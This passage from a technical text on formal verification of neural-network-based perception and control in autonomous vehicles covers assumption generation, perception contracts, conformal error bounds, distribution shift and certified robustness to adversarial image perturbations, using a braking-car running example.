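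If the network estimates the distance from an image, step 3 of the method has no equivalent. The property would have to hold for every image that shows an obstacle at distance d, including all variations in vehicles, backgrounds, weather and lens dirt. An engineer can define the set of images that differ slightly from a given photograph, but a property over that set covers only robustness around one image.

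In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues remove the camera and the network, and calculate which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate. They model the controller and vehicle as finite-state systems.

1. Connect the controller to the vehicle and let the estimates take any value at any time.
2. Mark every violation of the safety requirement as an error.
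3. Hide everything except the estimates and, if desired, the true states. Where this makes several situations indistinguishable and one of them is an error, treat them all as an error.
4. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

The remainder is the weakest assumption. It allows exactly the sequences of estimates that are certain to keep the system safe, so it is no stricter on the network than safety requires, given the information still visible after step 3.

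The controller and vehicle are safe by construction under this assumption, so the whole system is safe if the camera and network satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues say it is infeasible to prove formally that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose testing networks against the assumption instead.

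### The taxiing study

One example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

In the coarsest model, the distance and the angle can each be left, centre or right. The controller and aircraft together have 99 states, and the weakest assumption that concerns only the estimates has seven. With 101 distance intervals instead of three, the model grows to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301 states, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. The size of the image network does not affect these figures because the model does not include the network.

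An assumption that also refers to the true position yields rules for single images. If the aircraft is right of the line and heading further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "right of the line, heading right", "right of the line, heading straight" and "on the line, heading right". Two of them are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, the only safe command. A test based on this rule accepts harmless errors that an ordinary accuracy test would count as failures.

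To find out how often a real network would break the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and recorded how often each true position led to each estimate. They put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the taxiing aircraft. As the run became longer, the probability of at least one violation approached 1, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. A violation means that safety is no longer certain, but the aircraft may still stay on the taxiway.

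The proof covers the finite model and every sequence of estimates that the assumption allows. In that model, a command moves the aircraft sideways by at most one interval, so the result depends on no crosswind or slippery surface moving it further. The frequencies are only estimated from samples, and they depend only on the true position, so they do not account for runs of bad images, which a long skid mark might cause.

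The same calculation for the braking car can be done by hand. Keep the rule that brakes when the estimate m is 28 m or less, and again assume that the car does not speed up while the brakes are off. An estimate can do harm only if it leaves the brakes off when they are needed, so the weakest assumption is

d ≤ v²/16 + v/10 ⇒ m ≤ 28.

This assumption is far weaker than the original bound of 1 m. At 20 m/s and a true distance of 27 m, the estimate may be at most 1 m too long, as before. At 50 m any estimate is safe, and at 10 m/s and 7 m an error of 20 m is also safe. Estimates that are too short never cause a collision, though they make the car brake too early. Engineers can test the assumption with labelled images, most of which should come from the last few metres before the car has to brake.

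### Perception contracts

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a related idea for continuous quantities. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and has to meet two conditions.

- Conformance: in every state of the invariant and every environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state of the invariant, the controller keeps the system within the invariant for every estimate in M(x).

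A perception error bound that depends on the state is a contract of this kind. If the car's estimates are within 3% of the true distance, the error can reach 3 m at 100 m, which would break a uniform bound of 1 m. But at 27 m the estimate is at most 27.81 m, so the car brakes in time, and at shorter distances the maximum estimate is lower. The 3% contract is therefore correct for the braking rule.

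Correctness concerns equations and code, and engineers can prove it. But in the work Miao and colleagues build on, researchers checked conformance only against data. Choosing the set of environments also takes judgement, because domain experts have to name the factors that matter for the network, such as rain or fog. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe contracts for learned components as records of assumptions and intended properties, which are not guarantees by themselves.

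A correct contract gives no protection if the network does not conform to it, as experiments by Miao and colleagues illustrate. They simulated cruise control in different weather and on different roads, using two existing image networks, one to detect vehicles and one to detect lanes. They selected 45 scenarios in which perception errors led to a safety violation. Their remedy calculates which true states could have produced a given estimate under the contract, and lets the controller act on the most dangerous of them. Under the 3% contract, an estimate of 28.5 m could come from any true distance between about 27.7 m and 29.4 m, so the controller would use 27.7 m.

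This preserved safety in 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) and lengthened the corrected journeys by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the set of possible states, which a second network had learned from data, was not fully conformant. The result for any scenario depends on whether the learned set contains the true state. All the evidence comes from simulation.

### Error bounds from test runs

Conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, rather than for all images. Engineers collect N errors on test data and sort them from smallest to largest. They take the error at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error will be within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 errors and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error.

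The method requires only that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it lies within the bound. This holds for any network and any shape of error distribution.

Successive images on one drive are not exchangeable, since each resembles the last. One remedy is to calculate a separate bound for every time step and divide α among the steps. For 90 steps and an overall α of 5%, each step's bound may fail with a probability of only 0.056%, so a finite bound requires at least 1,799 test runs. If engineers instead use only the largest error from each run, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound, but the error at one bad time step then determines the bound for the whole run.

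*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes error bounds that depend on the state, because a network's errors often vary more with position or speed than with time. A longer study later that year, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), divides the state space into regions and takes the largest error from each run within each region. It splits α among the regions so that all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − α. A search algorithm chooses the regions' borders, giving more weight to early steps because errors at those steps have longer to grow. The bounds are then used as worst-case noise in a closed-loop reachability analysis.

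They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car is too weak to climb a hill without first gaining momentum on the opposite slope. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and another chooses the thrust. The data consisted of 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, with blurred images. The table compares the method with the best result of an approach whose bounds vary with time.

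| | Seven regions | Bounds that vary with time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the widths of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Widest reachable set | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Test runs that stayed within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Verification time in hours | 256 | 48 |

With two or three regions, the reachable sets were larger than under the time-based approach, but four regions were enough to make them smaller. The extra time comes from reachable sets that straddle a border between regions, because the tool has to follow each part separately.

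The reachable sets are proved for the 90 steps, assuming the error bounds hold. Those bounds come from sampled runs, so the 95% guarantee holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the sampled ones. Geng and colleagues present the blur as a distribution shift because the network was trained on clear images. But they calculated the bounds from runs with the same blur, so the guarantee covers only that blur.

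For the braking car, engineers could drive 999 approaches to an obstacle and record the largest overestimate of the distance during each one. If the 990th smallest of these values is 0.9 m, the bound of 1 m holds for the next approach with probability at least 99%. By the earlier proof, the car then avoids a collision with at least that probability, provided the brakes and the other parts meet their rely conditions.

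If the value is 1.4 m, the threshold has to rise from 28 m to 28.4 m. The car then brakes earlier, so the camera takes different pictures during the stop. Geng and colleagues collect their data with the controller they later verify, so the engineers would have to repeat the drives with the new threshold.

A guarantee of 99% per approach is also weak for a fleet that makes 10,000 approaches a day, because it permits the estimates to leave the bound on 100 of them. To reduce the permitted rate to one in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 test approaches, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted list. They would have to draw these approaches from the same mix of roads, light and weather as the journeys the guarantee is meant to cover.

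## Writing distribution shift into the specification

An error bound from test drives holds only while the car meets the same mix of roads, light and weather as in the tests. A car tested between May and September will meet far more fog in November. An engineer can write such a change into the specification by widening the error that the controller must tolerate, letting the parameters of the physical model vary, or limiting how far the probabilities of different situations may move. Each method requires different knowledge about the shift.

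### A wider error bound

Suppose fog makes every estimate 12 m too long, perhaps because the network has learned that pale, blurred vehicles are far away. The car still brakes only when the estimate is 28 m or less, which now means a true distance of 16 m or less. Since the car covers 2 m between estimates, it begins to brake between 14 m and 16 m from the obstacle. The square of its impact speed is 400 − 16 · 16 = 144 if it brakes at 16 m and 400 − 16 · 14 = 176 if it brakes at 14 m, so it hits the obstacle at 12 to 13.3 m/s.

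The simplest repair is to replace the rely condition |m − d| ≤ 1 with |m − d| ≤ 12. The threshold v²/(2b) + vT + e then becomes 25 + 2 + 12 = 39 m, and the earlier proof works with the new numbers. The car now stops in time in both fog and clear air, without having to detect which it is in.

The drawback is that the car brakes early. The new condition also permits estimates that are 12 m too short, so the car may brake for an obstacle 51 m away and stop 26 m in front of it. Even with perfect estimates, it stops 12 to 14 m from the obstacle. If tests show that fog only lengthens the estimates, the engineer can write −1 ≤ m − d ≤ 12 instead. The threshold stays at 39 m, but the car never brakes for an obstacle more than 40 m away.

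A separate fog layer with a speed cap would avoid the early braking on clear days. At speeds up to 15.2 m/s, the old threshold of 28 m is enough for errors of 12 m. A monitor would have to detect the fog before the car came close to an obstacle.

This encoding is suitable when the error on every frame in the new conditions has a known upper bound. It reuses the error injector with a larger bound. It fails in fog so dense that the network detects no obstacle, because the estimated distance is then effectively infinite and no threshold is high enough.

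### Varying the parameters of the model

The condition |m − d| ≤ 12 permits an estimate that is 12 m too long on one frame and 12 m too short on the next. Real fog would probably affect successive frames similarly. An engineer can express this by making fog a model parameter that stays constant throughout a run.

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines tolerance for controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. The system model has parameters δ, such as a vehicle's mass or the strength of the wind, which determine how runs begin and how likely each next state is. δ₀ represents the expected conditions. The requirement φ is a formula in signal temporal logic, so every run has a margin by which it satisfies or violates φ.

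- The system tolerates δ if every run that is possible under δ has a margin of at least zero.
- The controller's tolerance is the largest set Δ of parameter values such that the system tolerates every δ in Δ.

For the car with the 39 m threshold, let b be the deceleration of the brakes and f the number of metres that fog adds to every distance estimate, and ignore other estimation errors. At 20 m/s the car avoids the obstacle if 200/b + 2 + f ≤ 39. With brakes of 8 m/s² it tolerates f up to 12 m, and with brakes of 6.25 m/s² it tolerates f up to 5 m. In clear air it tolerates brakes as weak as 5.4 m/s². Separate bounds on b and f could not express this trade-off, because they would permit the weakest brakes and the thickest fog together.

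A collision gives □(d > 0) a margin of exactly zero, which satisfies the definition, so the engineer should require a small gap, such as d > 0.1.

One line of algebra gives the car's tolerance. For a neural network in a random environment, Zhang and colleagues consider the exact set intractable, since it can have any shape and may consist of separate pieces. They therefore take an estimate of the tolerance and search it for counterexamples, which are values of δ under which some run violates the requirement. They look for the one closest to δ₀ because they consider small deviations more likely in practice and more useful to the designer.

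The search has two layers. The upper layer chooses parameter values, and for each one the lower layer simulates the system repeatedly and looks for the run with the smallest margin. The upper layer then uses the results and each value's distance from δ₀ to choose the next values. Both layers use an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which needs only the simulator's outputs and no equations.

Zhang and colleagues also add a heuristic that directs the search towards deviations whose worst run looks less like the worst run under normal conditions. A network tends to overfit to the system in which it was trained, so its worst run should change once the parameters have moved far enough to cause trouble. In one car simulation, two deviations had nearly the same distance from δ₀ (0.190 and 0.184) and nearly the same margin (0.130 and 0.125). But the cosine similarity to the normal worst run was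 0.900 for one and 0.995 for the other, so the heuristic favours the one at 0.900.

The table shows the smallest harmful deviation that each method found in three runs, measured as a normalised distance from δ₀. The single search is an existing tool that combines distance and margin into one score. Each method could use about 10,000 simulations per run.

| System | What varies | Single search | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
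|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circular path | Force, speed and steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two walls | Speed and steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Vehicle mass, acceleration limits of the car in front | Not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
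| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a smaller deviation than the single search in all four systems where both produced a result, though the difference for the water tank was tiny. The heuristic helped in four systems and hurt in two. With only three runs each, the small differences mean little. The lander's result is the most worrying, because a very slight change in wind, turbulence or gravity made it violate its requirement.

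A search of this kind can show that a controller does not tolerate a deviation, but a harmful deviation may still exist if the search finds nothing. The search also covers only the parameters built into the simulator. To test a camera-based controller in fog, the simulator would have to produce realistic images at every fog density. Zhang and colleagues mention VerifAI, a toolkit that varies features such as brightness to find failures in systems with a learned perception component. The encoding fits shifts that can be described by a few physical quantities with known effects, such as a heavier load or a wetter road.

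### Why a rely condition cannot limit a distribution

Zhang and colleagues include probabilities in their model, but their definition of tolerance depends only on whether a bad run is possible. A parameter that made fog thirty times as common without making any new run possible would not change the tolerance. They leave versions with probabilistic guarantees to future work.

Rely conditions have the same limitation. A rely condition permits or forbids each step, regardless of how often the step occurs. Two environments that can produce the same traces therefore satisfy the same rely conditions, even if a trace is common in one and rare in the other. The same is true of (A, G) contracts and the temporal logic formulas engineers use to write them, since these are also evaluated on one trace at a time.

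Suppose the network's estimate leaves the 1 m bound on 0.0001 of approaches in clear air and on 0.01 of approaches in fog. If 1% of approaches are foggy, the overall error rate is

0.99 · 0.0001 + 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.000199.

If the share of fog rises to 30%, the rate becomes

0.7 · 0.0001 + 0.3 · 0.01 = 0.00307.

A fleet that makes 10,000 approaches a day would go from two errors a day to 31. Yet every trace that can occur in November could already occur in summer, including foggy approaches with an error. So both before and after the shift, the condition |m − d| ≤ 1 is false for this environment, and a condition loose enough to allow the errors is true.

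Adding a fault counter to the state, as in the counting program, helps within one run. For example, the engineer could assume that at most two of any five consecutive estimates are bad. Because this assumption rules out traces with more bad estimates, the median of the five always lies within the range of the good ones, and the braking rule could use it after allowing for its age.

The counter cannot express the share of foggy approaches, because each approach is a separate run. The engineer could define a run as 1,000 approaches and permit at most 20 foggy ones. If each approach has an independent 1% chance of fog, about 0.15% of runs will exceed this limit by chance, without any shift. Jones's rule then places no further requirements on the controller. The limit also doesn't constrain the probability of fog on the next approach. A limit on the long-run share of fog over an infinite run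 would avoid chance failures, but no finite number of approaches could violate it.

### Bounding the change in probabilities

Engineers who cannot predict November's distribution may still be able to bound its distance from the one they tested on. The choice of distance measure matters a great deal.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here it is 0.29, the change in the probability of fog. The new error rate is therefore at most 0.000199 + 0.29, or about 0.29. This bound is nearly a hundred times the true rate because it covers the case where every approach affected by the shift ends in an error.

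A likelihood-ratio bound limits the factor by which the probability of any trace may grow. Foggy approaches have become 30 times as likely and clear ones less likely, so the new error rate is at most 30 · 0.000199, or about 0.006, which is only twice the true rate. But no finite factor covers conditions that had no chance of occurring in the tests. If the probability of snow rose from zero to 1%, the likelihood ratio would be unbounded, whereas the total variation distance would be only 0.01.

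| What the engineers know beforehand | Bound on the new error rate |
|---|---|
| The old rate, and a total variation distance of at most 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The rates in fog and in clear air, but not the share of fog | 0.01 |
| The old rate, and that no trace becomes more than 30 times as likely | 0.006 |
| The rates in fog and in clear air, and that at most 30% of approaches are foggy | 0.00307 |

The last row is the tightest because it uses knowledge of what changed. It assumes that only the mix of weather has shifted and that November's fog is no harder for the network than the fog in the tests. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their reliability measure on the same kind of weighting. They define a classifier's unreliability as the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at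 random from an operational profile, which describes how people will use the system. They insist on modelling the profile explicitly because reliability depends on use as well as on the software.

The engineer can also work backwards from an acceptable error rate. If the client accepts one error in 1,000 approaches, up to about 9% of approaches may be foggy. This gives an assumption about a distribution, "at most 9% of approaches are foggy", and a matching guarantee, "at most one approach in 1,000 has an error". The engineer still needs a notation for writing this pair and combining it with others.

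### Rely conditions on probabilities

One option is to put the probabilities into the rely condition. *Probabilistic Concurrent Kleene Algebra* (2013) extends an algebraic version of Jones's rules to systems with random behaviour. In *Probabilistic Rely-guarantee Calculus* (2014), McIver, Rabehaja and Struth derive rules that give lower bounds on the probability that a concurrent program is correct, and apply these rules to a faulty version of the sieve of Eratosthenes.

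In the algebraic version, a rely condition is a program R that runs alongside the component S. The specification holds if R and S together lead from the precondition to the postcondition, and if the guarantee includes everything that S can do. The error injector works similarly. In the probabilistic version, a program maps each state to a set of probability distributions over next states. A scheduler chooses among these distributions, and its choice may depend on the current state and the history so far.

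A rely condition can therefore permit exactly those distributions in which a fault has probability at most p. Two environments with the same traces can now satisfy different conditions. For the car, the environment's first step could choose the weather, with fog having probability at most 0.3. Its second step could cause an error with probability at most 0.0001 in clear air or 0.01 in fog. The scheduler's worst choice then gives the same error rate as before, 0.00307.

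The first of these steps is essential because if the assumption applied only after the weather was fixed, it would have to hold in fog too, and the best available bound would be 0.01. The engineers must know the maximum probability of each kind of environment step in every state, which is more than they need for an average over many journeys.

Combining such programs is harder than combining ordinary ones. McIver and colleagues point out that one program may refine another when each runs alone but not when each runs in parallel with a third. They therefore use a stricter, step-by-step comparison for parallel programs. Their model also requires a finite number of states, so an engineer would have to divide distances and speeds into intervals.

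### Probabilities for whole contracts

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attaches a probability to a whole contract instead of to each step. The engineer describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and a simulator turns the scenes into traces. The probability of a contract (A, G) is the probability that a trace from this distribution satisfies A ⇒ G.

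ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence: proofs, which give a probability of 1; simulated tests, which give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence level; and assumptions stated by the engineer. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, their composition holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, lower bounds of 0.997 and 0.99 give 0.987. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent, because it covers the worst case, in which they never coincide.

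One of the case studies is an emergency-braking system that takes the median of the readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned component. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy for sufficiently wide vehicles and the laser's accuracy in air free of rain and snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading. This part of the proof needs no assumption about the learned component, so it holds under any shift in the images.

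Both guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours they had shown that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a whole, both at 99.8% confidence. For a drone flying along a wall, the corresponding bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence.

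The rule for combining two sets of conditions contains the shift explicitly. If A₁ describes the conditions that the proof covers, the overall probability is at least

p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁)).

When rain becomes more common, P(A₁) falls below 35% and somebody has to recalculate the result. Another weakness of the tests is that p₂ depends on the mix of scenes within the 65% of cases where A₁ is false. The engineer must therefore supply the complete distribution beforehand, and the tool does not allow for departures from it. Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound only for the simulated system. In the braking study they also simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so the result gives no information about a real image network.

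Distribution shift can also make vacuous satisfaction more common. The perception contract (L, E) requires an accurate estimate only in daylight and clear air. When the share of fog rises from 1% to 30%, the probability of violating the contract falls from 0.000099 to 0.00007 because the contract applies to fewer approaches. Actual errors, however, become 15 times as common. An engineer who reports the probability of violating a contract should also report the probability that its assumption holds.

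### Contracts on sets of systems

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that some requirements, such as mean response time and reliability, cannot be checked on single runs. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a component satisfies it if all the component's traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of components, and a component satisfies it by being a member.

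The standard example is non-interference, from computer security. A system has this property if any two runs that start with the same public data end with the same public data, whatever the secret data were. A single run can neither prove nor refute this. A similar requirement for the car could be that, in any two approaches with the same initial distance and speed, one in fog and one in clear air, it must begin to brake at distances that differ by no more than 2 m.

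A logic can compare traces without accounting for their probabilities. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) defines the logic HyperLTL, whose formulas use the quantifiers "for all traces" and "for some trace". Whether a formula is true depends only on which traces are in the set, so two environments that can produce the same traces satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas, even if one has 1% fog and the other has 30%.

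Hypercontracts are more flexible because they do not prescribe what a component is. A hypercontract pairs a set of permitted environments with a set of acceptable complete systems. A component implements the hypercontract if it forms an acceptable system with every permitted environment. An engineer could model each component as a random process, permit only environments with at most 9% fog and the known error rates, and accept only systems with at most one error in 1,000 approaches.

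This expresses the wanted assumption directly and would also allow operations such as the quotient, which derives the requirement on a missing part. But the engineer would first have to define composition and refinement for these random processes. The theory also takes the set of permitted environments as given, so someone still has to establish that November belongs to it.

### Test results that allow for a bounded shift

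Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to compute a bound on new errors that holds with a chosen probability. It normally assumes that the new errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but engineers can relax this assumption if they know a limit on how far the distribution can shift.

If the total variation distance is at most 0.005, for instance, the probability that the next error exceeds a given bound can rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. To keep that probability below 1%, the engineers calibrate for 0.5%, so with 999 test approaches they use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th. The method stops working once the shift exceeds the permitted error probability. At a distance of 0.29, no number of test approaches gives a finite bound that holds with 99% probability, and the highest probability the engineers can guarantee is just under 71%.

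A likelihood-ratio bound works better. If the shift makes no trace more than 30 times as likely, the engineers can calibrate for 1% divided by 30, or one in 3,000. This takes at least 2,999 test approaches, compared with 99 without a shift.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to predictions about a running system. The method predicts the rest of a run and calculates the predicted run's margin. On recorded runs, it measures how far the predicted margin exceeded the true one. It then subtracts an allowance from each new predicted margin to give a lower bound on the true margin that holds with high probability. The allowance grows with ε, the limit on the shift, and ε = 0 gives the ordinary method. In an experiment where the bound was meant to hold at least 80% of the time, only the version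 that allowed for the shift met that target. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time.

For the braking car, ε would have to come from outside the method. Summer test drives cannot show how much fog there will be in November, though weather records might. A limit on the share of fog also doesn't account for an aged camera or a type of vehicle the network has never seen. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) distinguishes methods that assume no shift, methods that assume a bounded shift, and its own monitor, which is meant to work under any shift. The monitor adjusts its allowance during operation, using feedback from the running system instead of prior knowledge.

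### Shift that the controller causes

In all these examples the weather changes independently of the controller. A controller can also shift the distribution of its own inputs, because its commands determine where the car goes and what the camera records next.

Imitation learning shows the effect clearly. A network learns to copy an expert driver's commands from recordings that cover only the situations the expert reached. If the network makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that the expert always avoided, where its training helps little and another mistake is more likely.

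Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much worse a network trained to imitate an expert can perform than the expert, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the bound. Let H be the number of steps in a run (the horizon), and let ε be the probability that the network's command differs from the expert's in a situation the expert would reach. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the network's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about min{H, εH²}.

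The square comes from adding up the consequences of the first mistake. The first mistake happens at step t with probability at most ε. In the worst case, the network never recovers and incurs a cost of 1 at each of the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over all steps gives an upper bound of ε · H(H + 1)/2 on the expected cost. With ε = 0.001 and a five-second run of 50 steps, the bound is 1.275. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, it would be 0.05. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the first bound to 5.05 and the second to 0.1.

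Better training can reduce the effect. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes approaches in which the network drives during training and the expert supplies the right command for each situation the network gets into. The expected number of mistakes can then grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* adds that such methods cannot improve on plain copying in the worst case, because the expert's advice is useless where recovery is impossible, such as after a car has hit an obstacle. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) finds that learners can avoid quadratic growth if they know in advance how each command changes the state.

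A specification cannot assume that the distribution of inputs is independent of the controller, because the controller's actions affect which inputs the system receives. A new braking threshold, for example, calls for new test drives even if the roads and the weather stay the same. In ScenicProver, the simulator receives the system's outputs at every step, so the distribution of traces depends on the whole system. A test result for the perception system therefore belongs to the distribution produced by the controller used in the test, and a new controller may lead the same network into situations where it does worse. Vin and colleagues list as an advantage of their approach that engineers need to re-test only the components they have changed. This holds for proofs, which cover every trace, but not for test results that depend on the controller.

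A worst-case error bound avoids this problem if it holds in every state the new controller can reach. With a proven bound of 12 m on every frame, the engineers could change the threshold without repeating the test drives. If the bound held on only 99% of approaches, then to skip the drives they would have to show that the new threshold shifts the distribution by no more than they have allowed for.

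## Writing adversarial inputs into the specification

A worst-case error bound covers errors caused by an attacker as well as those caused by fog, because the braking proof does not depend on how likely an estimate is. Ignoring probability made rely conditions a poor way to describe distribution shift, but it helps here because an attacker does not draw inputs from a distribution. The hard part is finding a bound that the attacker cannot exceed.

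### The attacker as an error injector

An error injector's guarantee condition permits even the steps an attacker would pick after studying the true distance, the speed and the network's weights. Ordinary errors would rarely produce the car's exact worst case, an estimate of 28.01 m at a true distance of 27.01 m. An attacker who controlled that metre of error would always choose it, and the car would still stop in time.

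*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know a network's internals, from black-box attackers, who at most know its training data or can query it. A proof from a rely condition covers both because it assumes nothing about what the attacker knows.

Mazzara uses one of his fault types, the fabricated update, only for malicious faults. However, the injector he writes out in full only cancels updates. If it could also fabricate them, his counting program could return the wrong result. The program lowers w from n to 0 while a counter rises, and the corrected recovery line resets w whenever the two no longer add up to n. Suppose n = 3 and the injector writes 0 into w after the first pass, when w is 2 and the counter is 1. The loop ends before the next check, and the program returns 1 instead of 3.

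The earlier rely condition, w′ ≥ w, excluded this step. Without that condition, the engineer can let the loop run while count < n. The injector may then write anything into w, and the program still returns n whenever it stops, because the injector cannot write to count. The engineer therefore has to decide which variables an attacker can reach and how far the attacker can change them.

### Scene, pixels or estimate

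For the car, the specification depends on whether an attacker can alter the physical scene, the pixels of the camera image or the network's distance estimate.

| Where the injector acts | What the engineer can bound | What someone must prove about the network | What the bound misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The size and position of a printed pattern | The error stays within 1 m on every image of every permitted pattern | Objects, lights and projections that nobody listed |
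| Pixels | How far each value may move from a given photograph | The error stays within 1 m on every image that close to the photograph | Strong local changes, and photographs outside the test set |
| Estimate | The distance between the estimate and the truth | Nothing further for the braking proof | Any attack that pushes the estimate past the bound |

The estimate is the easiest place to put the injector, because |m − d| ≤ 1 is already the rely condition. But this condition assumes what the other two rows would have to establish. It also fails against an attacker who can write to the connection between the network and the braking rule, because that attacker can report any distance and no property of the network limits the damage.

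The scene is closest to what a real attacker would change. For example, a specification could allow any printed pattern up to half a metre square on the back of a van. The proof would then have to cover every image the camera could take of such a van, at any distance, from any angle and in any light. No formula describes this set of images, so *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a generative model, a network that produces images from a few inputs. A verifier can then work with those inputs instead of the pixels. The result covers a printed pattern only if the generative model can produce images of it.

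### The spoofed gate

Burns and colleagues mention an attack on the sluice gate that needs no neural network. A mechanism could leave the gate where it is and send the expected sensor signals at the expected times. The controller would run its usual opening program, as its specification requires, but the field would stay dry. In their other example, someone reverses the meanings of "up" and "down" and swaps the two sensors. Everything then appears to work, but the gate closes when it should open.

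The controller meets the first version of the specification only vacuously, because that version assumes that the top sensor is on exactly when the gate is open, which is false here. The engineer used this assumption to replace the gate with the sensor in the derived version, which relies on the sensor coming on within two minutes of the motor starting upwards. The spoofed signals satisfy that condition, so the controller meets the derived specification with all the assumptions true, and the system still fails. A check on the variables that the software can read would find nothing wrong.

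The car is open to the same attack. Suppose an attacker adds 60 m to every estimate. At 20 m/s the estimates fall by 2 m per frame, just as they would for a real obstacle 60 m farther away. The estimate never reaches 28 m, and the car hits the obstacle at full speed.

### Norm-bounded changes to an image

Most formal work on adversarial inputs puts the injector at the pixels, where the set of permitted images has an exact definition. Scale every colour value of an image x to lie between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change in any single value. The usual threat model lets the attacker replace x with any image in

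B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε}.

With ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which a person would hardly notice. Other threat models use the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or count how many values change. Delseny and colleagues stress that the measure is the analyst's choice, not a property of the world.

A classifier is robust at x if the correct class has the highest score for every image in B(x). Its robustness is certified if a verifier has proved this, which is a stronger result than a failed search for an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which such a proof exists.

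The corresponding property of a distance network N is |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ c for every x′ in B(x). If c is 0.6 m and the estimate for the unaltered photograph is within 0.4 m of the truth, every permitted attack leaves the estimate within 1 m of the truth, and the braking proof applies, but only for that photograph.

### Why a verifier does not list the images

The ImageNet photographs used in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) are 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, so each consists of 150,528 values. With 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has 362,508 digits. Restricting the attacker to ε = 2/255 leaves about five levels per value, but the number of images the attacker can make from a single photograph still has about 105,000 digits.

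A verifier instead propagates ranges, as it does for a network with measured inputs. If every xᵢ in a first-layer weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ + b can move by at most ε, the sum can move by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|. This single calculation covers the whole set, and the time it takes depends on the number of values, not the number of images.

The formula also shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose the distance estimate were a single weighted sum. To keep it within 1 m at ε = 2/255, Σ|wᵢ| could be at most 127.5. The average absolute weight across the 150,528 values would then have to be less than 0.001, so taking one value from black to full brightness would move the estimate by less than a millimetre on average.

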